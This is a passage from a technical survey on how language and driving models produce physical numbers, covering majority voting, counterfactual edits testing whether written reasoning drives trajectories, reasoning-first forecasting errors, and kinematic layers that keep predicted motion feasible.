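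When an answer contains several numbers, combining the samples one number at a time can also break a physical law that every sample obeys. Suppose 2 kg/s of water flows into a pipe with three outlets, and three samples give the outflows as (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each sample conserves mass, but taking the median or majority vote for each outlet gives (1, 1, 1), a total of 3 kg/s. The means add up to the correct 2 kg/s, but means can break a law in which quantities multiply. If one sample has a current of 1 A through 2 Ω and another has 2 A through 1 Ω, the voltage is 2 V in both, but the mean current times the mean resistance is 2.25 V. Voting on complete answers avoids both errors.

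### When a majority vote fails

A majority vote makes the model's most common answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct. Suppose each sample is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and all wrong samples give the same value. A vote among five samples is wrong if at least three of them are:

P(wrong) = 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

If *e* is 0.2, the vote is wrong 5.8% of the time. If *e* is 0.6, it is wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. With 25 samples, the two figures become 0.04% and 85%.

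Wrong answers are less likely to change the result of the vote when they differ from each other. If *e* is 0.6 but no two wrong samples agree, the correct answer wins whenever at least two of the five samples contain it. The vote is right at least 66% of the time, even though most samples are wrong.

Real models show both effects. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model. A single answer was correct about 27% of the time, while the vote was correct on 45% of problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the wrong answers were scattered. But at least one answer was correct on 88% of problems, and the vote hardly improved after about 64 samples. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates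 for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on 6.6% of problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but a different answer won the vote.

It is reasonable to assume that repeated answers to one prompt are independent. Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between such answers beyond what the difficulty of the problem explains. But difficulty varies greatly, and an average error rate doesn't show this variation. If *e* is 0 in half of all driving situations and 0.4 in the other half, the average is still 0.2, but a vote among five is wrong about 16% of the time instead of 5.8%.

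Voting can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five-sample votes on mathematics problems with two very small models. An ideal rule that votes only where voting helps was between 1.09 and 1.74 times as accurate as voting on every problem, and used less than a third of the computation. No real system could match this, because the rule has to know the correct answers, but the gap shows that voting often did harm.

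Voting also works poorly for physical quantities because it counts nearly equal answers as different. Suppose five samples are −0.6, −0.7, −0.8, −5 and −5. The vote returns −5, although three of the five samples indicate gentle braking. The median is −0.8 and the mean is −2.42. Rounding to whole numbers first would give −1 three votes, but the result can then depend on where the rounding boundaries fall. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Daheim and colleagues study, avoids this by choosing the sample with the highest average similarity to the others, so −0.6, −0.7 and −0.8 raise each other's scores. They also use these scores to decide when a model should decline to answer.

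None of these rules can correct an error that most of the samples share. If DeepSeek V2.5 had wrongly answered −5 for the time to collision in four of its five responses, the mode and the median would both have been −5, and the mean −3.8.

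## Whether the written reasoning determines the number

When most of a model's responses share an error, the remedy depends on where the error comes from. According to the third premise, it comes from the reasoning text, and any mistake there carries over into the final number. The −5 m/s², for instance, seemed to result from a miscalculated time to collision. But a model can also write sound reasoning and then give a number that does not follow from it. The language models on the ring road, for example, discussed all the relevant quantities and still chose speed changes that led to stop-and-go waves.

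### Two opposite failures

As before, p(a | x, r) is the probability of the number *a* given the prompt *x* and the reasoning *r*. If the number depends on the reasoning, this probability changes with *r*, and a mistake in *r* makes a wrong number more likely. If it doesn't, the probability is nearly the same for every *r*. Premise 3 is then false for that model, and correcting the reasoning would not improve the number.

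The written reasoning and the number can agree without one depending on the other. For example, a driving model that receives an image of a red light might write "stop" and plan a stop, basing each directly on the image.

A better test, suggested earlier for the −5 m/s² case, is to hold the prompt fixed, edit the reasoning and let the model write the number again. If correcting the time to collision removes the hard braking, the mistake caused it; if the answer stays at −5 m/s², something else did.

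The test needs controls. A model may respond to any change of wording, so researchers should compare the edit with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. A sampled number can also change by chance, so they should reuse the same random seed or draw many samples. Results are hardest to interpret when the edited text contradicts the prompt. A model that keeps its original answer may be ignoring the edited text, or giving more weight to good measurements in the prompt than to a false statement in the edited text.

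### Contradictory reasoning in a single scene

Researchers have run this test mainly on vision-language-action models for driving. These models take camera images, write text about the scene and output a trajectory, which is a list of the car's planned positions over the next few seconds.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on one scene, in which a car accelerates straight ahead through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching the crossing, the light has turned red and the car must brake, the car should speed up, it should turn left, or it should turn right. If the trajectory follows the text, the five alternatives should produce clearly different paths. The team repeated the test with the images hidden, the car's motion history hidden, and both hidden.

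| Model | Images and motion history | Images only | Motion history only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 (driving) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| OpenREAD (driving) | No effect | No effect | Some effect | Clear effect |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (general-purpose) | No effect | No effect | Unusable output | Unusable output |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B (general-purpose) | No effect | No effect | Unusable output | Unusable output |

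The team also removed the reasoning completely. With images and motion history available, Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory stayed the same and OpenREAD's changed somewhat, while the two general-purpose models produced unusable output. The general-purpose models apparently needed some text before the trajectory, although its content made no difference.

Chembu and colleagues conclude that the two driving models' reasoning is "functionally decorative with respect to action". One scene cannot support such a general conclusion. The injected text also contradicted the images, and a car is right to keep going at a green light even when the text describes the light as red. OpenREAD's trajectory did respond to the text once the images were removed, so this model seems to give the images more weight than the text without ignoring the text entirely.

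In 1,000 cases from the rest of the benchmark, the prompt described a change to the scene, such as a red light instead of a green one, and asked for a new trajectory. Orion, one of ten driving models in the study, returned almost the same trajectory in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive in 89.0% and SimLingo in 80.4%. WiseAD did so in only 17.5% of cases, and its trajectory changed in the right direction in 48.7%. Because the change was described in the prompt, these results concern the effect of any text on the trajectory, not only the effect of the model's own reasoning.

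Across all 13 models, accuracy on the benchmark's 7,285 cause-and-effect questions was almost uncorrelated with the error in ordinary trajectories (r = −0.1). But a comparison between models cannot show whether any one model's trajectory depends on its written reasoning.

### Edits across hundreds of scenes

A much larger experiment found that the text does have an effect, and that it differs greatly between models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They edited each model's own reasoning in five ways:

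- deleting it
- replacing it with dots of the same length
- swapping in a decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision as a different one
- negating the decision with a fixed template

With *D* for the average distance between two trajectories, the effect of an edit is

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

The subtraction removes the part of the shift that rewording alone would cause. For comparison, the team measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. All values in the table are in metres.

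| Model and dataset | Deleted | Dots | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
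| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in meaning, with shifts 14% to 19% as large as the shift from blanking the cameras. The same model did not respond in the CausalDriveBench scene. The larger experiment is better evidence because it covers hundreds of scenes and controls for wording.

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed the trajectory barely more than paraphrasing the reasoning did, so the text added almost nothing to what the images and motion history provided. But a wrong decision in the text still changed the trajectory. Errors in the reasoning can therefore make a model's numbers wrong even when it does not need the reasoning to predict them.

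AutoVLA and ORION showed nearly the opposite pattern. Deleting their reasoning or replacing it with dots had a larger effect than any change to the decision, so these models depend more on having some text than on what it means. Still, rewriting the decision moved AutoVLA's trajectory by 8% to 10% of the camera effect.

A small percentage does not prove that a model ignored the edit. Changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should shift the trajectory by perhaps a metre or two, whereas blanking the cameras removes nearly all of the model's information about the road. The study does not report how far each trajectory would have moved if the model had fully followed the edit.

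Manalu and colleagues also used software to erase from the images the object that a model's reasoning had cited. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the new trajectory did not always match the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the edited images, its reasoning changed to nudging left, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

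### Agreement without dependence

For each scene in which the model's written reasoning specified left or right, the same team checked whether the unedited trajectory ended on that side.

| Model and dataset | Scenes in which the directions matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |
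| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |

For the two Alpamayo models, the written direction predicted the trajectory no better than chance. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories ended a median of 7.06 m apart, compared with 0.01 m for Alpamayo-1.5.

AutoVLA's text and trajectory agreed most of the time, but changing the decision in the text had only a modest effect on the trajectory. The driving instruction that the model also receives could explain this, because an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn. Alpamayo-1.5 had the lowest agreement, but its trajectory changed the most when the meaning of the text changed.

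The Alpamayo figures may be too low because of how the team measured direction. A car that nudges left around a truck and then returns to its lane can end up on either side of the line it started on, especially on a bend. Both published examples of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning describe such nudges.

### Binding the trajectory to the decision

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, describe a simulated crash involving a model called MindDrive. In five frames leading up to the crash, the model wrote that it would maintain a slow or moderate speed, but its planned trajectory accelerated. The car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames.

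To measure such conflicts, the team classified every three-second trajectory with a fixed rule. A trajectory counts as stopping if its final speed is below 0.5 m/s, as slowing or accelerating if its speed changes by more than 1 m/s, and as keeping speed otherwise. MindDrive's written decision disagreed with its trajectory on 83.5% of frames. This figure depends heavily on the categories, and it fell to 19.8% when the team compared only whether the car would yield, by slowing or stopping.

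When MindDrive's text and trajectory disagreed on recorded frames that allowed a comparison with an expert driver, the text was wrong in 71% of cases and the trajectory in 13%. Forcing the trajectory to match the text would therefore have made many plans worse.

Commit2Drive, the team's own model, must output a decision to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, along with a target such as the final speed. Learned codes turn the decision and target into an input for the model's trajectory planner. Ordinary training data contain one trajectory per scene, so a planner can learn to produce it from the scene alone, without using the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each scene a separate trajectory for every decision that would be safe and legal there.

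Disagreement between the decision and the trajectory fell to 1.8% of frames on ten test routes. When the researchers forced a different decision, the trajectory followed it on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. In a version of the model with 2.0% disagreement, leaving out the additional trajectories had the largest effect, raising disagreement to 25.0%, while removing the codes raised it to 15.0%.

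The model learns this link from examples, so it may not hold in a new scene. The car's actual motion differed from the written decision on 52.4% of frames, which the team attributes to constant replanning.

Binding the trajectory to the decision makes premise 3 true by design, because a wrong decision now leads to a wrong trajectory. This did not worsen Commit2Drive's overall driving performance. Its driving score was 78.50, while MindDrive's was 78.04 in its own paper and 73.24 when Zhang and colleagues ran it.

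### From trajectories to written numbers

Most of these driving models do not write their trajectories as ordinary text. The Alpamayo models pass information from a language model to a separate diffusion network, ORION passes a single planning vector to its planner, and AutoVLA chooses from a special vocabulary of small movements. Each model has to learn how its text should affect its trajectory, and may learn to rely on the images instead.

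When a chat model writes out its reasoning before giving an acceleration, the reasoning can influence the number directly because both are part of the same text. But that text also includes the measurements in the prompt, and the model may answer from those instead. How much it relies on its reasoning probably depends on the task. If a calculation is too long for the network to complete in one step, the model has to use the written intermediate results, but it may not need them for a rough judgement about braking.

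The driving experiments provide little evidence about models that write coordinates as text. Manalu and colleagues considered one, AutoDrive-R2, but left it out because they could not edit its decision without disrupting the coordinates. The two general-purpose models in CausalDriveBench have no separate trajectory output, but the test covered only one scene.

Time-series forecasting, where a model continues a series of numbers, provides a closer test. In *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Time-R1 to write reasoning and then a forecast, usually of 96 values, all as text. They then kept the past values fixed and either inserted reasoning from a different example or reversed the main conclusions, for instance by changing a rising trend to a falling one. They also trained a separate version to answer without reasoning. The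 table shows how much the squared error rose in each case compared with the normal model.

| Dataset | No reasoning (separate training) | Reasoning from another example | Reversed conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly (ETTh1) | 3.2% | 10.9% | 14.1% |
| Electricity, every 15 minutes (ETTm2) | 4.3% | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Wind | 6.9% | 17.5% | 22.3% |

The written numbers therefore depend partly on the reasoning. If the changes to the forecast were unrelated to its original errors, their squares would add up, and reversing the conclusions would have moved the forecasts by about 38% to 47% of the normal model's typical error. This shift is noticeable, but the past values still had a strong influence.

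Wrong reasoning did more harm than no reasoning, which resembles the result for Alpamayo-1.5. But Zhou and colleagues did not include a paraphrase control, and reasoning from another example produced most of the increase seen with reversed conclusions. Some of the effect may therefore come from any mismatch between the text and the data.

### Whether reasoning makes forecasts more accurate

If mistakes in the reasoning can carry over into the number, correct steps can also improve it. Time-R1's squared error was 3% to 6% lower than that of the version trained to answer directly. The training reward made a much larger difference. When Zhou and colleagues removed the part of the reward based on squared error, the error rose by about 72% on the two electricity datasets and 103% on the wind data, although the model still wrote reasoning.

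In *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes long reasoning, without training it on the forecasting data. It had the lowest squared error of ten methods on five of ten datasets, and tied for the lowest on a sixth. On medical data recorded during surgery, its error was 57% higher than the best method's. The main comparison was with specially trained forecasting models, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

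The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 three times on each example, and the runs with longer reasoning more often had the lowest error. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because each comparison was between runs on the same example. But the researchers did not control the length of the reasoning, so its content may have mattered more than its length.

DeepSeek-R1's performance also varied greatly between studies. Zhou and colleagues, who included all three of the earlier paper's authors, tested the same model without extra training. On two air-quality datasets, its squared error was 2.4 and 2.6 times as high as in the earlier study, while another method, Time-LLM, had almost the same error in both studies. The prompt, the settings or the choice of test examples must have made a large difference, far larger than the gain from reasoning in Time-R1.

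### The enormous errors in reasoning-first forecasts

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers four language models gave directly with the answers they gave after reasoning. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The two prompts were nearly identical, except that one asked the model to think step by step before giving its forecast.

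Reasoning before forecasting reduced error on Context-is-Key, a benchmark in which each example includes text with information that the past values do not contain, such as a limit that future values will not exceed. The score, which measures the error of a set of 25 forecasts, fell from 0.267 to 0.220 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.784 to 0.593 for Gemma-3-4B.

The results are very different on a second benchmark, Time-MMD, which pairs series from nine subject areas with written reports. It measures squared error in units of each series' normal variation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the geometric mean of this error rose from 4.3 with direct answers to 606 with reasoning first, about 140 times as high. A geometric mean is much less sensitive to extreme values than an ordinary average.

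A few subjects account for nearly all of the increase. Llama's error on health data rose from 143 with direct answers to about 3 × 10¹⁴ with reasoning first, and its error on environmental data rose from 1.0 to about 28,000. Qwen2.5-3B's error on security data, which count people receiving food aid, rose from 163 to about 6 × 10¹¹. The following table leaves out these three subjects, the ones where the paper reports extreme failures.

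| Model | All nine subjects, reasoning first | Other six subjects, direct | Other six subjects, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 331.5 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 606.2 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.4 | 0.44 | 1.3 |

Reasoning first was still worse on the remaining subjects, but by a factor of about 1.6 to 3 instead of hundreds. For Llama, this difference comes from one subject, agriculture, where its error rose from 1.3 to 470. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, had no errors in the billions, but its error on energy data rose from 1.0 to 33. Reasoning helped all four models on only one subject, whose reports include detailed unemployment figures.

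The paper reports only averages for each subject, so it does not show how many forecasts were extreme. Llama's average for health covers 600 forecasts. A single value in one 12-week forecast could produce that average if it were wrong by about 1.5 billion standard deviations, and so could an error of 17 million standard deviations in every value.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the extreme errors to wrong scales or units. The health series gives the percentage of patients with flu-like illness, which ranges from 0 to 8, but Llama seems to have predicted numbers of patients instead. A simple range check would reject a percentage in the millions. The reports for the security data never give the size of the numbers, which range from 18 million to 20 billion.

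This explanation is incomplete because both prompts also listed the past values, which showed the correct scale. Direct answers usually stayed close to that scale, although Qwen2.5-3B also made an enormous error on health data without reasoning. The models may have introduced the wrong unit in their reasoning and then continued with it, which would be an inherited error. Researchers could test this by correcting the unit in the reasoning text and having the model write the forecast again.

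The scoring rules also contribute to the contrast between the two benchmarks. Context-is-Key limits the score for any one example to 5, so a forecast in the billions counts the same as a very bad one. Average squared error has no such limit, so reasoning could improve most forecasts and still raise this error if it occasionally produced an enormous number.

Irrelevant text also affected reasoning-first answers more than direct ones. When the researchers added sentences from other tasks to Context-is-Key examples, the error rose by about 20% for direct answers and 29% for reasoning-first answers.

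In their own method, a numerical forecasting model proposes possible futures, and the language model only ranks them by how well they fit the text. The method was at least as accurate as the numerical model alone in all 16 combinations of models and benchmarks. A mistake in the language model's reasoning can still lead to a poor choice, but it cannot introduce a new unit because the language model does not write the forecast.

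### Training the reasoning and the number together

Another approach keeps the written number but changes how the model learns to produce it. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combine log loss on the reasoning with the squared-error loss from RAFT on the final score:

−log p(r | x) + λ (y − E[ŷ | x, r])²

The first term trains the model to write the reasoning *r*. The second brings the mean of the model's possible scores, given *r*, close to the true score *y*, and λ sets the balance between them.

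Training has two stages because the model's own reasoning differs from the reasoning it first learns from. After the first stage, the model writes new reasoning for the training examples. The second stage uses this text, so the model learns to give accurate scores after the kind of reasoning it will write.

TRACT scored the quality of texts better than earlier methods on four datasets. The scores could take only a few whole-number values, so the experiments do not show whether the method would prevent errors of scale or unit in physical quantities. The model computes the mean after writing only one chain of reasoning, and a serious mistake in that reasoning can shift every score that goes into the mean.

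## Where physical consistency comes from

According to the fourth premise, a direct predictor avoids these problems because its training rewards closeness to the true value and it computes the number directly from the state. But the plain neural networks in the car-following study often crashed, which casts doubt on this. Research on trajectory prediction shows how often direct predictors break physical limits and what prevents it.

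### Infeasible motion in predictions and recordings

A trajectory predictor uses a map and the recent positions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians to predict their positions over the next few seconds. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) tested HPTR, a neural network that does this, on Argoverse 2, which contains 250,000 recorded scenes of city traffic. HPTR takes five seconds of motion and predicts positions at 0.1-second intervals for the next six seconds. It writes no reasoning text and does not output positions as tokens.

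The team counted a vehicle's step as infeasible if the acceleration exceeded 8 m/s² in either direction, or if the path curved more tightly than a circle with a radius of 3.3 m (a curvature of 0.3 per metre). Pedestrians had the same acceleration limit and a top speed of 10 m/s. The team applied these limits to both the predictions and the recordings of what people did.

| | Recorded data | HPTR | Baden and colleagues' model |
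|---|---|---|---|
| Steps beyond the acceleration limit | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Steps beyond the curvature limit | 8.7% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Steps beyond any limit | 9.3% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Trajectories with at least one such step | 27.0% | 88.0% | 0% |

The recordings contain accelerations of up to 202 m/s², about twenty times that of gravity. No car did this, so the fault must be in the measurements. Acceleration can be calculated from three successive positions:

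a = (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁) / Δt²

With Δt = 0.1 s, a 10 cm error in the middle position changes the acceleration by 20 m/s², and an error of about 1 m produces 202 m/s². Curvature is just as sensitive at low speed, because it is the change in heading divided by the distance travelled. A car moving at 0.5 m/s covers 5 cm per step, so a one-degree heading error gives a curvature of 0.35 per metre.

Baden and colleagues suggest that HPTR learns to reproduce this noise. That is probably only part of the explanation, because infeasible steps affect a larger share of trajectories in HPTR's predictions than in the recordings. In the recordings, 73% of trajectories have no infeasible steps, and the rest average about 21 each. In the predictions, only 12% have none, and the rest average about 12 each.

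The way training measures error may explain the difference. If one of the 60 predicted positions is 5 cm out of line, the average position error rises by less than a millimetre, but the acceleration at that point changes by 10 m/s². Training that reduces position error therefore does little to remove small jumps.

Training HPTR on a predictive objective did not make its predicted motion feasible. The original model used a loss based on the probability of the true position. Baden and colleagues also retrained it with Huber loss, a variant of squared error that directly rewards closeness to the true position. This version broke the limits on 26.7% of steps and in 99.6% of its predictions. In a companion study, *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained HPTR with Huber loss and found infeasible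 steps in 89.1% of trajectories.

### The kinematic layer

Baden and colleagues removed the infeasible steps by changing what the network predicts. Instead of positions, their network outputs control inputs, which for a vehicle are an acceleration *a* and a turning rate ω at each step. A fixed set of equations, called a kinematic layer, then calculates the motion. In simple form, with *v* for speed, θ for heading and *x* and *y* for position, the equations are:

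vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ Δt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ωₜ Δt

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ cos θₜ Δt

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ sin θₜ Δt

The network's raw output *z* can be any number, so the layer first converts it with a function that levels off at the limits:

a = 8 tanh(z)

A raw output of 0.5 gives an acceleration of 3.7 m/s², and a raw output of 50 gives 8 m/s², which is the limit however extreme the raw output is. The turning rate has a similar limit, and the layer also reduces the acceleration if the speed would otherwise become too high.

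The layer is part of the network during training, whereas clipping would enforce a limit only after the prediction was finished. The loss still compares calculated positions with recorded ones, and training adjusts the control inputs to reduce the difference.

The equations have to suit the road user. A pedestrian can step sideways, which the vehicle equations do not allow. Even the closest fit of these equations to recorded pedestrian motion had an average error of 0.52 m. Using separate accelerations in the two horizontal directions reduced the error to 0.0002 m.

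### What the layer costs, and what it leaves out

HPTR predicts six possible trajectories for each road user. The usual error measure is the average distance between the closest of these trajectories and the recorded positions. With equal training, adding the kinematic layer raised this error by 28%, from 0.82 m to 1.05 m. Further changes to how the network handles interactions between road users reduced it to 0.97 m. In the companion study, adding a kinematic layer raised the error from 0.88 m to 1.10 m.

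Some of this added error comes from faults in the recordings, since a feasible trajectory cannot match an impossible one. Even with control inputs chosen to follow the recordings as closely as possible, an average error of 0.21 m remained. This is close to the increase of 0.22 to 0.23 m in the two studies, although the errors need not simply add up. A network that copies measurement noise can therefore score better than one that predicts what the car did.

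The layer enforces only the equations and limits built into it. A car on a curve needs a sideways acceleration equal to its speed squared times the curvature. At 15 m/s and the maximum curvature of 0.3 per metre, that is 67.5 m/s², about eight times what tyres can provide on dry asphalt. Separate limits on acceleration and curvature permit this motion, so a rate of 0% does not mean that every trajectory is physically possible.

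The layer also does not make a prediction fit the situation. It allows braking at 5 m/s², which is well within the limits, even when the car ahead is holding a steady speed. The companion study tested left U-turns, which did not occur in the training data. The average error was 7.4 m for plain HPTR and 10.3 m with a kinematic layer, so the feasible trajectories were further from the actual ones.

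Abouelazm and colleagues also built the shape of the road into the output. Their network computes a path as a weighted average of the left and right road edges, then predicts how fast the car moves along it. On left U-turns, the error fell to 3.1 m. When the team altered the road shape in 100 scenes, 66% of HPTR's trajectories had at least one point off the road, compared with 1% of the new network's.

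### Language models that continue a physical series

A language model has no kinematic layer, so the numbers it writes can be physically consistent only if it has learned the relevant regularities. One way to test whether it has learned them is to give it a series of measurements without explanation and see whether it can continue the series.

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, did this with Llama-2. The prompts contained about 1,000 values with three digits each, and no instructions. One series came from the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

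xₜ₊₁ = 3.9 xₜ (1 − xₜ)

This rule is chaotic, so two series with nearly equal starting values soon diverge. Other series came from random motion and the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. For most systems, the model's error in predicting the next value kept falling as it received more of the series.

Llama-2 also learned how uncertain the next value was. In one version of the logistic map, the researchers added a little noise to *x* before each step. This noise changes the next value most where the curve is steep and hardly at all near *x* = 0.5, where the curve is flat. The spread of the model's predictions followed this pattern, although nothing in the prompt described it.

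However, a model can continue the series accurately without having learned the rule. If 1,000 earlier values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one of them is usually within 0.0005 of the current value. Copying the value that followed it gives an error of at most about 0.002, close to the rounding error of the series. Liu and colleagues found that the model's error fell much like that of simple statistical methods, including one that counts how often each state follows another. They also tested only one-step predictions from true values, so errors could not build up as they do in a simulation.

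Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for physical quantities inside Qwen3-14B. They gave the model the positions of three masses connected by springs and asked it to predict the third mass's position for 32 more steps, supplying the true positions of the other two throughout. The prompt never mentioned energy, but some of the model's activations correlated with the system's kinetic and potential energy. The correlations were strongest in the middle layers and grew as the prompt included more of the past motion.

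Because a correlation does not show that the model uses these activations, Song and colleagues estimated how much each group of activations contributed to the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, the groups that correlated more strongly with energy also contributed more, but in failed forecasts this relationship was weak or absent. The position of the third mass correlated with activations too, but those activations did not contribute more than others, so the energy result probably does not just reflect the input numbers.

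The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers did not change the energy-related activations to see whether the forecast changed. They compared only 20 successful and 20 failed forecasts, and in nearly all the failures the prediction became almost constant. Even if the model tracks energy, the study does not show that its predictions conserve it.

### An orbit predictor without a law of gravity

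Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts motion accurately has also learned the law behind it. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had the same basic design as a language model and learned by next-token prediction, but its training data contained only coordinates, each represented as one of 7,000 tokens. They found that tokens with log loss worked better than continuous coordinates with squared error, which is further evidence that next-token training does not by itself make numbers inaccurate.

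The network predicted orbits accurately. Its mean squared error after 100 steps was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. To find out what law they implied, the team used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine of a mass, and did not include distance at all.

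Missing information in the orbits does not seem to explain the network's wrong formula. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could not work out the mass from the coordinates. But the researchers included two true forces from each test system in the further training, enough to determine everything in the law except the distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal the ratio of their masses, and again got a wrong formula. A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

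Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model can predict well without learning the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the earlier moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board often contained mistakes but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, and training had not rewarded them for learning more. The same could happen when training with squared error, since any loss rewards only what improves the predictions it measures.

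These networks had no physics textbooks in their training data, so the results may not apply to general language models. The researchers also ran a small test on three general models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet, with its sun at the origin, and the forces at 10 of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were. The model had to predict the other 440 forces.

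In the example prompt, the outcomes are easy to predict with the inverse-square law. At (−26.06, −7.01), the squared distance is 728.3 and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, so their product is 0.0212. A second position gives the same product. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance then predicts every other outcome, such as 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at the last position. Most of the three models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover the law from any model's predictions. All three can easily give Newton's law when prompted, so they seem to have failed to identify where it applied.

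The test used only five solar systems, and stronger models have appeared since. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the team asked whether models had yet moved from prediction to understanding, not whether they could. Song and colleagues mention a 2026 follow-up suggesting that building a few basic assumptions into such a network brings it closer to the true law.

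### The right formula with the wrong number

A language model can also choose the correct law and still give an impossible answer. In *APEX*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that modern language models understand physics qualitatively but fail at quantitative tasks such as predicting when a collision will happen. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on mechanics problems and counted an answer as correct if every number was within 5% of the true value.

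| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Projectile motion | 88% |
| Collision | 44% |
| Circular motion | 24% |
| Motion in a straight line or under constant acceleration | 8% |
| Several moving objects | 0% |

The collision questions asked whether objects would collide or how fast they would move afterwards, so the table does not measure timing separately. The 8% is also misleading, because only 28% of the fields in those answers contained valid numbers, so many of the failures may have been formatting errors.

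One of the failed answers shows the arithmetic in full. An object starts at 13.15 m/s and accelerates at −2.77 m/s² for 9.03 seconds, and the question asks for its displacement. GPT-4o chose the correct formula:

d = ut + ½at² = 13.15 × 9.03 − ½ × 2.77 × 9.03²

The two terms are 118.74 and 112.93, so the answer is 5.81 m. GPT-4o wrote 59.36 m, which implies a second term of about 59, roughly half the correct value. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies small errors, but a 1% error in the second term would change the answer by only about 20%.

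GPT-4o's displacement of 59.36 m is also inconsistent with the rest of its answer. It correctly calculated a final velocity of about −11.9 m/s. Under constant acceleration, the average velocity is halfway between the initial and final velocities, which here is 0.63 m/s and gives a displacement of 5.7 m in 9.03 seconds. A program could catch the error by comparing the numbers in the answer, without knowing the correct displacement.

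To address this, Huang and colleagues run a physics simulation and put its results in the prompt. GPT-4o then answered between 88% and 100% of the questions in each category correctly, but it could copy numbers the simulator had calculated. In a second test, a simulated robot had to avoid moving obstacles, and the simulator predicted the outcome of each possible move. The share of runs without a collision rose from 20% to 100% at the easiest level and from 0% to 60% at the hardest. These percentages are all multiples of 20, so there may have been only five runs per level.

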